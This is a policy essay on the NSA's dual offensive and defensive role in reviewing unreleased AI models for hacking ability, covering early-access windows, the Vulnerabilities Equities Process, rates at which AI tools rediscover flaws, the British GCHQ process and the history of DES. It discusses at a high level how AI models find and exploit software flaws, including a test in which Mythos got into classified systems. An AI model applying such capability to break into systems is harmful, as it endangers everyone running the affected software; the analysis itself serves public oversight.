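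De Mooy argues that this much secrecy is unnecessary. For decades, export-control rules have stated publicly how long an encryption key or how powerful a computer must be to need a licence, while the government has kept its assessment methods classified. Equivalent rules for AI would name the kinds of hacking ability that trigger a review. Everyone could then see any change to the published part, though the NSA could still make the secret part stricter or looser.

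### Using the access window

During the 30 days before other partners get a covered model, an offensive agency could test it on software that foreign governments use. The agency might find new flaws, develop working exploits and get a good idea of how an enemy would use the same model later. The Congressional Research Service describes the window as time to probe models for "offensive and defensive cyber applications". That could mean checking what attackers might do with a model, or testing it for use in American operations.

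Measuring a model's ability to hack is hard to separate from developing a weapon. To learn whether a model can break into a brand of router, a tester has to let it try. If it succeeds, the tester has measured the danger and also has a way into routers of that brand. A defensive agency would run the same test, so the only difference is whether the agency then tells the manufacturer or keeps the method for its own use.

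A company that hosts the model on its own computers can see how heavily the government uses it, and perhaps what the testers ask, if the contract allows that. If the company hands over a copy for use inside a classified network, it may see nothing. The August framework reportedly puts officials from different departments in charge of the reviews, so someone from another department might notice the NSA using a borrowed model for its own work. That person would still need a reason to object, and it isn't clear that the rules forbid this use.

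The effective window can also grow. At the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group on June 26, and the administration cleared a broad launch about two weeks later, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. De Mooy concludes from this episode that nobody outside knows when the window starts, what justifies an extension or what happens when it ends. An agency that wanted to keep a model almost to itself could ask for another week of safety testing, and the request might look the same as a sincere one. No public evidence connects the NSA's hackers to the GPT-5.6 delay.

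### Choosing who gets the model early

The partners use their early access to find and repair flaws in their own products and networks. Every repair protects Americans, but it also protects any foreign target that runs the same software. An offensive agency might therefore prefer a short list of partners, or one that left out the makers of products it was exploiting. A defensive agency would put the makers of the most widely used software first, then add organisations that can't afford good security. *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) leans towards the defensive approach, since Section 2 directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models "where appropriate".

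Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that in April the NSA had Mythos Preview but CISA, the agency responsible for helping hospitals and banks, did not. This is less suspicious than it looks, because it happened before the order, when Anthropic decided who got access. Anthropic had briefed CISA on the model, and losing more than a third of its staff may have slowed CISA down. The Treasury and the National Cyber Director were already negotiating wider access for civilian agencies.

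The other episode is closer to what a critic would predict. Anthropic wanted to give about 70 more companies access to Mythos, and the White House objected. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* concluded that the government had "apparently sought to monopolise" the model's abilities through the NSA's access. The reported reasons for the objection were more ordinary. Officials including David Sacks thought Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits*, and they worried about security after outsiders got into the model through one of Anthropic's vendors. Any attempt at a monopoly did not last, since on June 2 Anthropic announced a much larger expansion, to roughly 150 organisations in more than 15 countries.

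A short access list can also be an honest mistake. In their essay *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Schneier and David Lie argue that such models work best on widely used software like that in their training data. Giving the big vendors early access therefore makes sense. But an attacker who knows industrial controls or medical devices well could use the same model on systems that its developer lacks the knowledge to check. Schneier and Lie want specialists in those fields to have access too. Each added specialist makes a leak more likely, so even a purely defensive agency might hesitate to include them.

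The government has kept the full list of partners secret, so outsiders cannot check it for odd omissions, such as a major maker of network equipment left out while its smaller rivals are included. De Mooy put the number of organisations with access at roughly 100 in August and found no published criteria for choosing them. Even a very odd omission would have several possible explanations, including political favouritism. The Center for American Progress imagines the administration approving one party's national committee as a trusted partner before an election and leaving out the other's. That would abuse the same power, but have no connection to hacking.

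### Keeping the flaws

Testing a model on real software uncovers flaws, and someone has to decide what to do with them. Section 2 of the order created a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of patches. The order required the Treasury to consult the NSA when setting it up, but it doesn't require the NSA to hand over the flaws it finds itself. Advising the clearinghouse may also help the NSA, because an agency that knows which products others are about to search can tell which of the flaws it has kept secret might be found.

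The possible gain is easiest to see with some invented numbers. Suppose a model finds 200 flaws in widely used software on the first day of its review, and the NSA waits 30 days before it reports any of them. Call each day on which only the agency knows about one flaw a "flaw-day". The delay then produces

200 flaws × 30 days = 6,000 flaw-days of exclusive knowledge.

This is an upper limit for the example. If the model found the flaws at a steady rate through the month, the agency would hold each for about 15 days on average, for a total of about 3,000 flaw-days. The total also falls whenever someone else finds one of the flaws. Most flaws are also of little use to an attacker, and Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* puts the share that attackers have historically exploited at 5 to 6 percent. At that rate, the example would include 10 to 12 useful flaws, or 300 to 360 flaw-days if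 the agency held each for 30 days.

That may be enough time. RAND found that building an exploit took a median of 22 days, which would fit within the delay, and models like Mythos have made the work much faster. An intruder also needs the flaw only once. After getting in, a spy can steal passwords or install a separate way back in, and a later patch will not undo either. The figure of 200 is also reasonable, since WinBuzzer reported that Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by early June. A 30-day delay on 10,000 flaws would produce 300,000 flaw-days.

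The delay puts everyone who runs the software at risk, because criminals or a foreign intelligence service might find the same flaws in the meantime. Just Security notes that organisations take weeks or months to install a patch after its release, so a month's delay adds to the time they would have been exposed anyway.

A defensive agency would report the flaws as soon as it had confirmed them, starting with the worst. Confirmation could take some time. Schneier and Lie point out that outsiders do not know how often Mythos raises false alarms, and that similar models have reported flaws in code that was already fixed. Sending 200 unchecked reports would not much help the few volunteers who maintain a free program. A delay of several days in reporting is therefore no reason for suspicion, but a delay of several months probably is, unless the repair is unusually hard to coordinate.

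Outsiders usually see only the date of the patch and sometimes a line of credit to the NSA, not when the agency found the flaw. Once the model is on sale, they could learn a little by running it on the software as it stood at the start of the review. If the model quickly found serious flaws that nobody had reported during the review, then either the NSA never searched that program or it searched and didn't report what it found. The experiment couldn't show which, but if the same thing happened with model after model, the NSA would need to explain why.

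### Which way the bias would run

An agency that wants hacking tools might set a low threshold so that more models had to go through it. A low threshold brings in more models a month early and gives the government a say in who sees them next. Kosiba's wish for "all the models" is consistent with this motive.

But the label also has drawbacks for an agency that wants tools. It brings in trusted partners, who start repairing flaws the agency might have used. It may delay a product the NSA could otherwise buy. It might also lead to export controls, and the Mythos 5 episode showed that restrictions on a model can cut off the NSA's own analysts. A high threshold would let most developers keep building and selling more capable models without interruption, and NSPM-11 directs the agency to get such models "without delay".

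The NSA also had Mythos Preview before any threshold existed, through an arrangement with the company. If a developer already works closely with the agency, the label adds little access and some inconvenience, so the offensive interest would favour leaving its models uncovered. If a developer keeps its distance, the label may be the agency's easiest way to see a model early. The agency might then be biased towards covering one model and against covering another that is equally capable. Applying a single threshold honestly would prevent this, but testers have some freedom in how hard they push each model, and most readers of the order think the director also rules on individual models.

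The conflict of interest is harder to correct because nobody knows whether it would make the NSA director's decision too strict or too lenient. When a drug company pays for a trial of its own drug, by contrast, a sceptical doctor knows to discount a favourable result. Congress could not fix the problem by telling the agency to be stricter or more lenient, because either might be what the offensive side wants.

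### What pulls the other way

The NSA is itself exposed to many of the flaws it leaves open. The US government relies heavily on Microsoft software, and the NSA's director, Rudd, is also responsible for the security of the government's classified systems. Having watched Mythos get into those systems in a test, Rudd has a strong personal reason to want flaws repaired. That incentive is strongest for products that both Americans and foreign targets use. It doesn't apply to software that is common only in China or Russia, but keeping quiet about a flaw there puts few Americans at risk. The difficult cases are products that American towns and small businesses use but the NSA does not. The agency could also protect its own machines from a flaw by blocking the traffic that would exploit it, while leaving everyone else exposed.

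How long a flaw is worth keeping secret depends partly on how soon rivals could find it. Just Security expects other companies to match Mythos and notes that Chinese developers have repeatedly caught up with American models within months. Semafor's *US National Security Agency reportedly using Mythos for hacking* puts the best open models less than a year behind the frontier. Schneier and Lie say the security company Aisle has reproduced many of Anthropic's published finds with smaller public models, although a flaw is much easier to find once someone has described it. An agency that expects China to find a flaw next month has a good reason to get it patched now, but also a reason to use it this week.

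AI companies can refuse to cooperate. Nguyen, the former NSA official, and Horowitz write that the national security agencies run on AI infrastructure they do not own, and that the United States is a customer that cannot replicate the technology. If a developer discovered that the NSA had used its unreleased model for hacking without permission, the developer could keep its next model out of the voluntary review, and other companies might do the same. That risk should make the NSA careful, since it would lose far more than it gained from one month of using the model.

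The pressure on companies to take part weakens this threat. A source told Axios that the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". The Center for American Progress is certain that OpenAI had taken note of the government's action against Anthropic when it agreed to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Companies may also be content to let the NSA do as it likes, particularly if they hope to sell to it. And a company can only object to misuse it knows about, and it may not know about misuse on a classified network.

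## How the government decides whether to disclose a flaw or keep it

A flaw that the NSA finds while testing an AI model should go through the same procedure as one its analysts find by hand. That procedure is the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), in which several departments decide together whether to tell a software maker about a new flaw or keep it for spying, military operations or police work. In Washington, an "equity" is an agency's stake in such a decision. The VEP is the government's main way of managing the NSA's dual mission.

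The government created the process in 2010 and kept its rules classified. By 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had leaked top-secret NSA hacking tools, and Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017) described growing demands for openness after the leak. On November 15 of that year the White House published a 14-page charter. Rob Joyce, who had previously run the NSA's hacking unit, was the White House cybersecurity coordinator. He had spent months reviewing the old rules, according to Henderson (2017) in *Post-WannaCry, White House Clarifies Approach to Vulnerability Disclosure*.

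### A flaw's path through the charter

Suppose an NSA analyst finds a flaw in a popular office router. The charter applies if the flaw is not publicly known and the government discovered it after February 16, 2010. The NSA then submits a description of the flaw, a list of the affected products and a recommendation to disclose it or keep it. The NSA also runs the executive secretariat, the office that receives the submission, circulates the paperwork and keeps the records.

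The secretariat has one business day to notify the other agencies, and any agency with a stake has five business days to agree or object. If one objects, the agencies have seven more business days to resolve the dispute. If they don't, the case goes to the Equities Review Board, which meets monthly, or sooner if necessary. Its ten members are the Defense, State, Treasury, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy and Commerce departments, the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the White House budget office. The NSA and Cyber Command take part under the Defense Department.

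The charter lists questions for members to consider. On the defensive side, they ask how many people use the router, how much harm an attacker could do with the flaw, how likely an adversary is to learn of it, and whether owners would install a patch. On the offensive side, they ask what intelligence the flaw could produce, whether the agency has another way to get it, and whether disclosure would expose its methods. They also consider relations with companies and allied governments. The charter presumes that disclosure serves the national interest in most cases, but it doesn't weight or score the questions, so two members could answer every question alike and still vote differently.

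The board tries to reach a consensus and votes if it can't. An agency with a stake can contest the result, and the dispute then goes to the National Security Council, the president's forum for foreign and military policy. If the decision is to disclose, the NSA should tell the manufacturer within seven business days where possible. If the decision is to keep the flaw, the board reconsiders it every year. The board can also choose something in between, such as limiting how the NSA uses the flaw or telling users how to protect themselves without explaining why.

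Other agencies therefore have more power over a router flaw than over the AI threshold. The Commerce Department can vote against the NSA on whether to disclose a flaw and appeal if it loses, but the NSA's director does not have to consult the department about the threshold.

The NSA's position as secretariat gives it limited control, since the secretariat has no casting vote. Its advantage is information, because other members learn about a flaw from the agency that found it and can hardly check a claim that the flaw produces irreplaceable intelligence. The process also depends on that agency submitting the flaw. If the NSA left one out, the other members would have no obvious way of noticing.

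### Flaws that never reach the board

Under the charter, agreements with companies or foreign governments, including non-disclosure agreements, can restrict what the government may reveal. A company that sells exploits can therefore make secrecy a condition of the sale. In 2016 the FBI paid an outside party to unlock an iPhone used by one of the attackers in San Bernardino, California. FBI officials then said the bureau had not bought the technical details and so had nothing to submit for review.

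A practical reason for this exemption is that sellers and allied spy agencies might stop sharing flaws with a government that was free to publish them. But it also rewards an agency for buying a flaw on restrictive terms, because the agency would have to submit a flaw it found itself to the board.

Other exclusions are easier to defend. The charter excludes flaws that security researchers or incident responders already intend to disclose quickly. It also doesn't treat bad configuration, or a device built without security features, as a flaw to review. The statute on annual reports about the process, reproduced on congress.wiki, requires the Director of National Intelligence to report to Congress on the excluded flaws, but it doesn't require that part to be unclassified.

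### Heartbleed and EternalBlue

The process became widely known because of Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL. An attacker could send a server a short message, claim that it was much longer, and get back whatever lay next to it in the server's memory, including passwords and encryption keys. Researchers made the flaw public on April 7, 2014. Four days later, as the privacy researcher Soghoian recounts in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026), Bloomberg reported that the NSA had known about the flaw for at least two years and had used it. Bloomberg cited two anonymous sources.

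The government denied this, stating that the NSA "was not aware of the recently identified vulnerability" until the public report. Schneier, a frequent critic of the agency, called the wording "word-game free" in *More on Heartbleed*. The dates also make Bloomberg's account hard to believe. OpenSSL's developers released the first version with the flaw in March 2012, so the NSA would have had to find it almost immediately. Wheeler adds in *How to Prevent the next Heartbleed* that researchers found no Heartbleed attacks in four large recordings of network traffic from before the announcement, though they could have missed attacks on a few chosen targets. On this evidence, Bloomberg's report was probably wrong, but outsiders cannot be certain.

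The EternalBlue case is much better documented. EternalBlue, an NSA exploit for a flaw in Windows file sharing, let an intruder take over a computer without the user clicking on anything. Former officials told The Washington Post in 2017 that the agency had used it for more than five years and that the intelligence it produced was extraordinary. They said the NSA warned Microsoft only after learning that the exploit had been stolen. Microsoft released a patch on March 14, 2017, and the Shadow Brokers published the exploit a month later.

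On May 12, hackers whom the American and British governments later linked to North Korea released WannaCry, a program that used EternalBlue to spread by itself. It encrypted the files on more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and demanded payment to unlock them. British hospitals cancelled thousands of appointments. In June, Russian military hackers used the same exploit in a costlier attack, NotPetya.

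Microsoft's patch had been available for 59 days when WannaCry struck, so the NSA's warning came early enough for organisations that installed patches within two months. It came too late for slower organisations and for those with old versions of Windows that Microsoft no longer routinely repaired. If the agency had disclosed the flaw years earlier, most of the victims would probably have been safe, but the agency would have lost years of intelligence whose value the public cannot assess. The government has not said whether the review board ever considered EternalBlue.

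### Thirty-nine disclosures

In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed more than 91 percent of the flaws that had gone through its internal review and affected products made or used in the United States. It did not say how long it had kept those flaws or whether it had used them first, and by this measure the flaw that EternalBlue exploited would eventually have counted as disclosed.

The first official count came out a decade later, when Senator Ron Wyden published figures he had received in the last days of the Biden administration, according to the journalist Zetter in *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*. In fiscal year 2023, the agencies together disclosed 39 flaws through the process. Of these, 29 were new submissions and 10 were flaws that the government had kept in earlier years and then reconsidered, so the annual review does lead to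 some disclosures.

The unclassified summary does not include the number of flaws that the government kept. The 39 it disclosed would be 91 percent of the total if it reviewed 43, but under 20 percent if it reviewed 200. Nobody knows how many of the 39 now have patches, either. The law requires that figure too, but ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* explains that the intelligence agencies do not collect it. This is strange, because a flaw that a manufacturer has heard about but never fixed remains useful to an attacker.

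### How often someone else finds the same flaw

Keeping a flaw is safest if nobody else will find it. Two studies from 2017 reached very different estimates of how often others do.

RAND took the exploits from 2002 to 2016 described earlier, which came from a private group that builds them, and checked how many of the underlying flaws other people had since made public. It estimated that outsiders find about 5.7 percent of a stockpile each year. The sample has the advantage of resembling what an intelligence agency holds, but the estimate leaves out flaws that a rival spy agency also found and kept secret, which matter most to the board.

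*Taking Stock*, by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, used developers' records of more than 4,300 flaws in the browsers Firefox and Chrome, the phone system Android, and OpenSSL to estimate how often two people report the same flaw independently. It estimated a rate of 15 to 20 percent a year. That is probably too high for an obscure industrial controller, because these programs are among the most closely searched and several of their developers pay for reports. On the other hand, people stop looking for a flaw once the developer has fixed it, which prevents some later duplicates and lowers the measured rate.

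The difference matters more the longer the government keeps a flaw. If others find a share *r* of the remaining secret flaws each year, the number found out of 100 after *t* years is

100 × (1 − (1 − *r*)^*t*).

If others find 5.7 percent of the remaining secret flaws each year, 94.3 out of 100 are still secret after one year and 88.9 after two, so others have found about 11 by then. The table shows the results for the other rates.

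| Annual rate | Basis | Found after one year | Found after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | RAND | 6 | 11 |
| 15% | Herr, Schneier and Morris, low | 15 | 28 |
| 20% | Herr, Schneier and Morris, high | 20 | 36 |
| 50% | Hypothetical | 50 | 75 |

The formula assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find and that the rate stays constant. But people find the easy ones first, so the number would rise quickly and then level off. The formula also leaves out theft, which can expose many flaws at once instead of one at a time, as rediscovery does. The Shadow Brokers, for example, obtained a whole set of tools at once. A board that relied on either study would therefore underestimate the risk of keeping flaws.

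But attackers don't always use a flaw that someone else has found. The security company VulnCheck identified 1,061 flaws found with AI in the first half of 2026, and attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3 percent, according to CyberScoop. That is about the same rate as for flaws in general. Most rediscoveries are therefore harmless. However, an intelligence agency would keep the flaws most useful in an attack, and a rival's use of one might never come to light.

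### Whether AI has raised the rate

Linux is the operating system that runs most of the internet's servers. Early in 2026, the developer Willy Tarreau said its security mailing list was receiving five to ten reports a day, up from two or three a week about two years earlier (quoted in Willison, 2026). Most were correct. Every day, the maintainers were also seeing two people find the same bug with AI tools, which Tarreau said "never happened before".

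Other projects reported the same thing. Clemens Lang of the software company Red Hat described several groups finding the same flaw during the embargo, the period when a developer prepares a fix before making the flaw public. A senior Linux maintainer, greg k-h (2026), replied that duplicate reports were arriving within the few days it took to approve a fix. The developer Bagnall (2026) wrote in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that "maybe a third of valid security bugs" in Samba, a widely used file-sharing program, were reported more than once.

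The Linux developers changed their rules in response. On May 8, Tarreau (2026) proposed in *Documentation* that anyone who finds a bug with AI must treat it as already public. The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* now includes the rule, on the grounds that several researchers find such bugs at once, "often on the same day". Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called AI-detected bugs "pretty much by definition not secret" in a message quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing*.

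Samba's one-third figure isn't an annual rate, so it doesn't belong in the formula. Bagnall was estimating from experience, and the duplicates arrived during a rush of people using similar new tools on the same code. Flaws that nobody found during the rush may be harder to find than those already reported. The rate could also jump again whenever a better model comes out.

*HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026), an experiment by the security company AISLE, tested how easily cheap models can repeat a discovery. It used 95 flaws that AISLE's own AI system had found in eight open-source projects. The researchers gave ten inexpensive models the flawed version of the code and the names of the files to examine, but no description of the flaw. Each model made four attempts. To score, it had to identify the same piece of code, cause and consequence as AISLE's system had. The best model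 found 65 of the 95 flaws, and the ten together found 85.

Naming the files made the task much easier, because someone searching from scratch has to decide which of thousands to examine. The company also sells this kind of search. Given a briefing on the code, the typical model found 81 percent of the flaws in programs written in JavaScript, a language common in websites, but only 31 percent of those in C, the language of OpenSSL and much other basic internet software. The flaws that a spy agency would most want to keep may therefore be among those that cheap models still miss. However, the researchers used no frontier models, and the NSA's main rivals would not limit themselves to cheap ones.

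Public records also suggest that flaws an agency has kept secret for years are increasingly likely to be found by others. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri et al., 2026), a study with co-authors from NIST, examined more than 300,000 entries in the public catalogue of flaws. The number of new entries more than doubled in 2026. Reports of serious flaws that had survived for at least ten years in widely used code became several times more frequent. If the NSA was keeping any of those flaws secret, they are now public.

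The effect on attackers is less clear. Lbath and colleagues found no noticeable change in the time between a flaw's disclosure and the first attack. But Joos (2026), in *AI finds plenty of security flaws*, cites VulnCheck figures showing that half of first attacks now come within 80 days of disclosure, down from 120 a year earlier. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) also concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of exploitation. These studies measure what happens after a flaw becomes public, so they can't show how many people knew about it beforehand.

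The true rate in 2026 is almost certainly well above 5.7 percent for popular open-source software. For flaws that an agency found with a commercial model, 50 percent a year is a reasonable guess. RAND's figure might still be about right for closed systems that few people can examine. Nobody has repeated either of the 2017 studies with new data.

### Too many flaws, too little time

The charter's procedure suits an agency that finds a few dozen flaws a year. Anthropic's Project Glasswing produced more than 23,000 findings, although Joos reports that only 126 had led to published entries by August. If an agency had that many findings and its partners disputed 1 percent of them, the board would have 230 cases to settle, or about 19 at each monthly meeting. *After the Flood* (2026), by former White House officials Jason Healey and Michael Daniel, argues that the coming surge of flaws requires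 changes to the process, which Daniel oversaw as President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator.

The deadlines look slow as well. When nobody objects, the process takes up to 13 business days: one for the notice, five for replies and seven to tell the manufacturer. An objection adds seven business days and the wait for a board meeting, so a disputed flaw could take two months. Duplicate reports of Linux bugs now arrive within days. The yearly reconsideration also looks slow. At RAND's rate, others would have found about 6 of 100 secret flaws before the board reconsidered them, but at a 50 percent rate they would have found 50.

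AI also changes the board's trade-off. Ofonagoro (2026), in *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On*, describes the risk that AI will help others find the flaws that intelligence agencies keep secret. AI can also find new flaws for the agencies cheaply. Both effects make any single flaw less valuable to keep, because it won't stay secret for long and the agency can replace it. The board could set a default for whole classes of flaws. For example, it could disclose any flaw that a commercial model finds in widely used American software unless an agency objects within a few days.

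Bagnall points out that a patch shows attackers which code was faulty, and that AI makes it easier to work backwards from the patch to an exploit. Disclosure therefore exposes anyone who patches slowly, as happened to EternalBlue's victims. This is a reason to coordinate repairs carefully, and perhaps to delay announcing a flaw that the manufacturer can't yet fix, but it is a weak reason not to tell the manufacturer.

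### Flaws found with a borrowed model

If NSA testers use a developer's unreleased model to find a flaw in someone else's product, the charter should apply as usual, since the flaw is newly discovered and not public. But Executive Order 14409 does not mention the VEP, and it makes the government's access to such models subject to "nondisclosure requirements".

The most natural reading is that these requirements protect the developer's secrets, such as how the model works. But officials could also treat them as one of the agreements that let a flaw bypass the board. Suppose the NSA uses a model lent by a company to find a flaw in a router. Reporting the flaw might reveal that the unreleased model exists and how good it is, and the company may have asked the government to keep that confidential. The agency could then cite confidentiality to justify withholding a flaw that its hackers want to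 use. The framework could prevent this with one sentence requiring the government to submit such flaws to the VEP, but outsiders don't know whether it already contains one.

The developer might find the flaws instead and report them directly to the manufacturers. The board would then have nothing to decide, because the VEP doesn't govern what a company discloses.

The Treasury's clearinghouse, now called Gold Eagle, adds a second route. According to the White House order, it "coordinates and deconflicts" searches for flaws and also finds flaws itself. Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government had promised too much but saw some value in helping organisations decide what to patch first.

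Flaws that the clearinghouse finds would probably skip the VEP, because the charter exempts research meant for quick disclosure, and that would help defenders. The order does not explain what happens when the clearinghouse finds a flaw that the NSA is already using. The NSA might have to give it up, or it might ask the Treasury to wait. "Deconflicting" usually means keeping two teams from getting in each other's way, so it could mean stopping companies from duplicating work or steering them away from a product that an intelligence agency is exploiting. The Treasury has a seat on the review board, so its officials would know whom to contact at the NSA.

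### Attacks on the mathematics of encryption

In December 2026 Soghoian wrote that the process is biased towards secrecy and probably does not apply to attacks on the mathematics of encryption.

Heartbleed was a mistake in one program that used a sound encryption method. A mathematical attack breaks the method itself. With elliptic curves, for example, it might be a fast way to calculate the secret number *d* from the public points *Q* and *G*. Every program that used the curve would then be vulnerable, even if its code had no mistakes. There would be no single manufacturer to tell and no patch to install. The method would have to be replaced, which could take years.

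Much of the charter supports Soghoian's reading. It covers information systems and products, and its procedure is designed for flaws that a manufacturer can repair. An official could classify a new mathematical technique as a way of breaking codes, which is the NSA's ordinary work, and never submit it. The cut-off date would also exclude anything the agency's mathematicians discovered before February 2010, even if it is still useful.

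One passage in the charter suggests that the process covers flaws in encryption methods themselves. If an agency finds a flaw in any cryptographic function that the NSA has certified or approved, in hardware or software, it must report the flaw to the NSA, which then submits it to the process. A widely used encryption method is a cryptographic function in the ordinary sense, and the NSA has approved many of them, including a common 256-bit elliptic curve. The wording covers more than faulty products, though the drafters may have been thinking only of those.

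So the charter does not exclude mathematical attacks, and Soghoian's claim is too strong as a reading of the text. It is more plausible as a prediction of what the NSA would do. The passage makes the NSA, which breaks codes, responsible for submitting flaws in them, and the NSA would also decide whether its own discovery counted as a flaw. There is no public record of the NSA ever submitting such a flaw, and the public does not know whether the agency was already aware of the weaknesses that AI companies reported in 2026.

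### The British process

Britain gives even more of this work to its signals intelligence agency. GCHQ, the NSA's closest counterpart, both breaks into foreign systems and houses the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which protects British ones. GCHQ published an outline of its equities process in November 2018. A panel of technical experts from the intelligence agencies first considers each flaw. Disputed cases go to an Equity Board within GCHQ, which brings in other departments when needed. The head of the NCSC chairs the committee that oversees the board, and can refer exceptional cases to GCHQ's director and then to the foreign secretary.

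Like the American charter, the British outline favours disclosure by default, requires a review of secret flaws at least once a year and exempts some flaws that come from partners. It also exempts flaws in products that their makers no longer support, on the grounds that nobody would write a patch. The WannaCry attack showed the weakness of that reasoning, because Microsoft released an emergency patch for Windows XP within a day, even though it had stopped supporting XP in 2014.

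The two countries guard against bias differently. The United States gives ten departments and agencies a seat on its review board and a right to appeal, so officials from outside the intelligence agencies can outvote the NSA. Britain keeps most decisions inside GCHQ but has GCHQ's defensive side, the NCSC, chair the reviews. In 2019 the NCSC reported BlueKeep, a Windows flaw that could have let malware spread from computer to computer as WannaCry did, and Microsoft patched it before anyone is known to have used it. Outsiders can't compare this one case with the flaws that GCHQ kept.

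Britain also has an outside inspector, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge who oversees the intelligence services. The commissioner examines how GCHQ runs the process and reports on it each year. The American charter provides for no outside inspector and relies on the member agencies to watch one another and on the NSA, as secretariat, to keep the records.

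## How the NSA shaped the DES cipher and the Clipper chip

Decades before the government had a process for handling software flaws, the NSA helped choose the encryption that American civilians used. In the 1970s it worked on an IBM design that became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which banks relied on for more than twenty years. In 1993 it supplied the cipher and the backdoor for the Clipper chip, which few people wanted. Enough documents about both have since come out to compare the agency's public role with its private aims.

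### How IBM's cipher became a standard

In 1968 the National Bureau of Standards, which later became NIST, began studying how to protect the government's unclassified computer data. It decided that all agencies should use one cipher and asked the NSA to help evaluate the candidates. A public call for designs in May 1973 drew few responses, so the bureau repeated it in August 1974. IBM then submitted a cipher based on Lucifer, which it had developed for uses such as a London bank's cash machines. By then the NSA had discovered the IBM project, given the project's leader, Walter Tuchman, a security clearance and started working with him. Staff from the bureau, the NSA and IBM took part in the work, according to NIST's *Data Encryption Standard*.

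A declassified NSA history describes an argument inside the agency over whether to help with the DES cipher. The eavesdropping side feared that a good public cipher would spread to governments in the developing world, drug traffickers and terrorists. But the agency had recently learned that the Soviet Union was listening on a large scale to the phone calls of the US government and defense companies, a strong reason to improve protection at home.

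The NSA chose to help with DES, then looked for ways of "minimizing the damage". A single influential standard might drive out competing ciphers and leave the agency's codebreakers with fewer to worry about. The NSA also considered whether a cipher could resist every attack except brute force, in which the attacker tries every possible key, yet still be breakable by someone with very expensive equipment. It pressed IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and they settled on 56. At the same time, it helped the company strengthen the rest of the design.

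This is the best evidence that the offensive mission affected DES, but the public could not see it for a long time. In an earlier release of the same history, the NSA blacked out the passages about the eavesdroppers' fears, the question about brute force and the request for 48 bits.

### Trying every key

A DES key is a string of 56 zeros and ones, so there are 2^56 possible keys, or about 7.2 × 10^16. An attacker who knows or can guess part of a message can try one key after another until the decrypted text contains that part. On average, the attacker has to try half the keys.

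In *Foreword to Cracking DES*, the cryptographer Whitfield Diffie (1998) recalls suspecting such a compromise in 1974. He reasoned that the NSA would not want a standard it couldn't read, but would get "a terrible black eye" if anyone caught it endorsing a weak one. When the bureau published the proposed cipher in March 1975, the short key looked like the agency's solution to this dilemma. Diffie first estimated that a $650 million machine could find a key in a week. He and Martin Hellman, a Stanford colleague, later lowered the estimate to $20 million and one day, which they published in June 1977.

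To try every DES key in a day, a machine has to test about 834 billion keys a second. Each extra bit doubles the work, so each proposed key length, eight bits longer than the last, takes 256 times as much work to search.

| Key length | Where it comes from | Time for the same machine to try every key |
|---|---|---|
| 48 bits | The NSA's request | 5.6 minutes |
| 56 bits | DES | 1 day |
| 64 bits | IBM's starting point | 256 days |
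| 80 bits | The Clipper chip's cipher | 46,000 years |

Other experts thought Diffie and Hellman were too pessimistic. A National Bureau of Standards report describes a workshop the bureau held in August 1976 on how someone might design a machine to recover DES keys. Most participants expected such a machine to cost $10 million to $12 million, take two to ten years to build, and then need six months to ten years to try every key, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978). One scientist predicted that by 1990 a machine that could try every key in a day would cost $72 million. Officials from the bureau pointed out that their existing computers would need 17,000 years, but the critics were worried about a machine built for the job.

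Nobody outside government built a DES key-search machine for another two decades. In 1993 Michael Wiener of Bell-Northern Research published a detailed design for one that would cost under $1 million and find a key about every three hours. In 1997 volunteers with ordinary computers on the internet found a key in five months. In July 1998 a purpose-built machine did it in 56 hours. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built it with two companies, one of which, Cryptography Research, described the project in *DES Key Search Project*.

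IBM's 64-bit key would have resisted a search for longer, but not indefinitely. At the 1998 machine's speed, a comparable search would have taken about 20 months. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every 18 months, the eight extra bits delay an equally fast search at the same price by 12 years.

In 1977 a 56-bit key was probably safe from criminals and most companies. It was much less safe from a government that could spend $20 million on a machine to break it. The NSA was the obvious candidate to build one, though the public doesn't know whether it did. The Soviet Union could have afforded one too, so if the NSA could break the cipher this way, its main rival could as well.

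### The unexplained tables

Many critics suspected that DES had a worse problem than its short key. DES cuts a message into blocks of 64 bits, splits each block in half and scrambles the halves over sixteen rounds. In each round it mixes some bits of the key into one half and looks up the result in eight tables, called "S-boxes", which each replace six bits with four. An attacker could undo the rest of the cipher with ordinary algebra, so its security depends almost entirely on these tables. IBM published the tables but would not explain how it had chosen their contents.

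In September 1976 the bureau held a second workshop, on the cipher's mathematics, which Branstad, Gait and Katzke summarised. Participants thought the design was sound but complained that they couldn't fully assess it without IBM's criteria. IBM replied that the NSA had asked it not to discuss some findings from testing. Members of the IBM team later gave conflicting accounts of the NSA's role. Alan Konheim said that IBM had sent the S-boxes to Washington and that they "came back and were all different". Tuchman insisted that the NSA "did not dictate a single wire".

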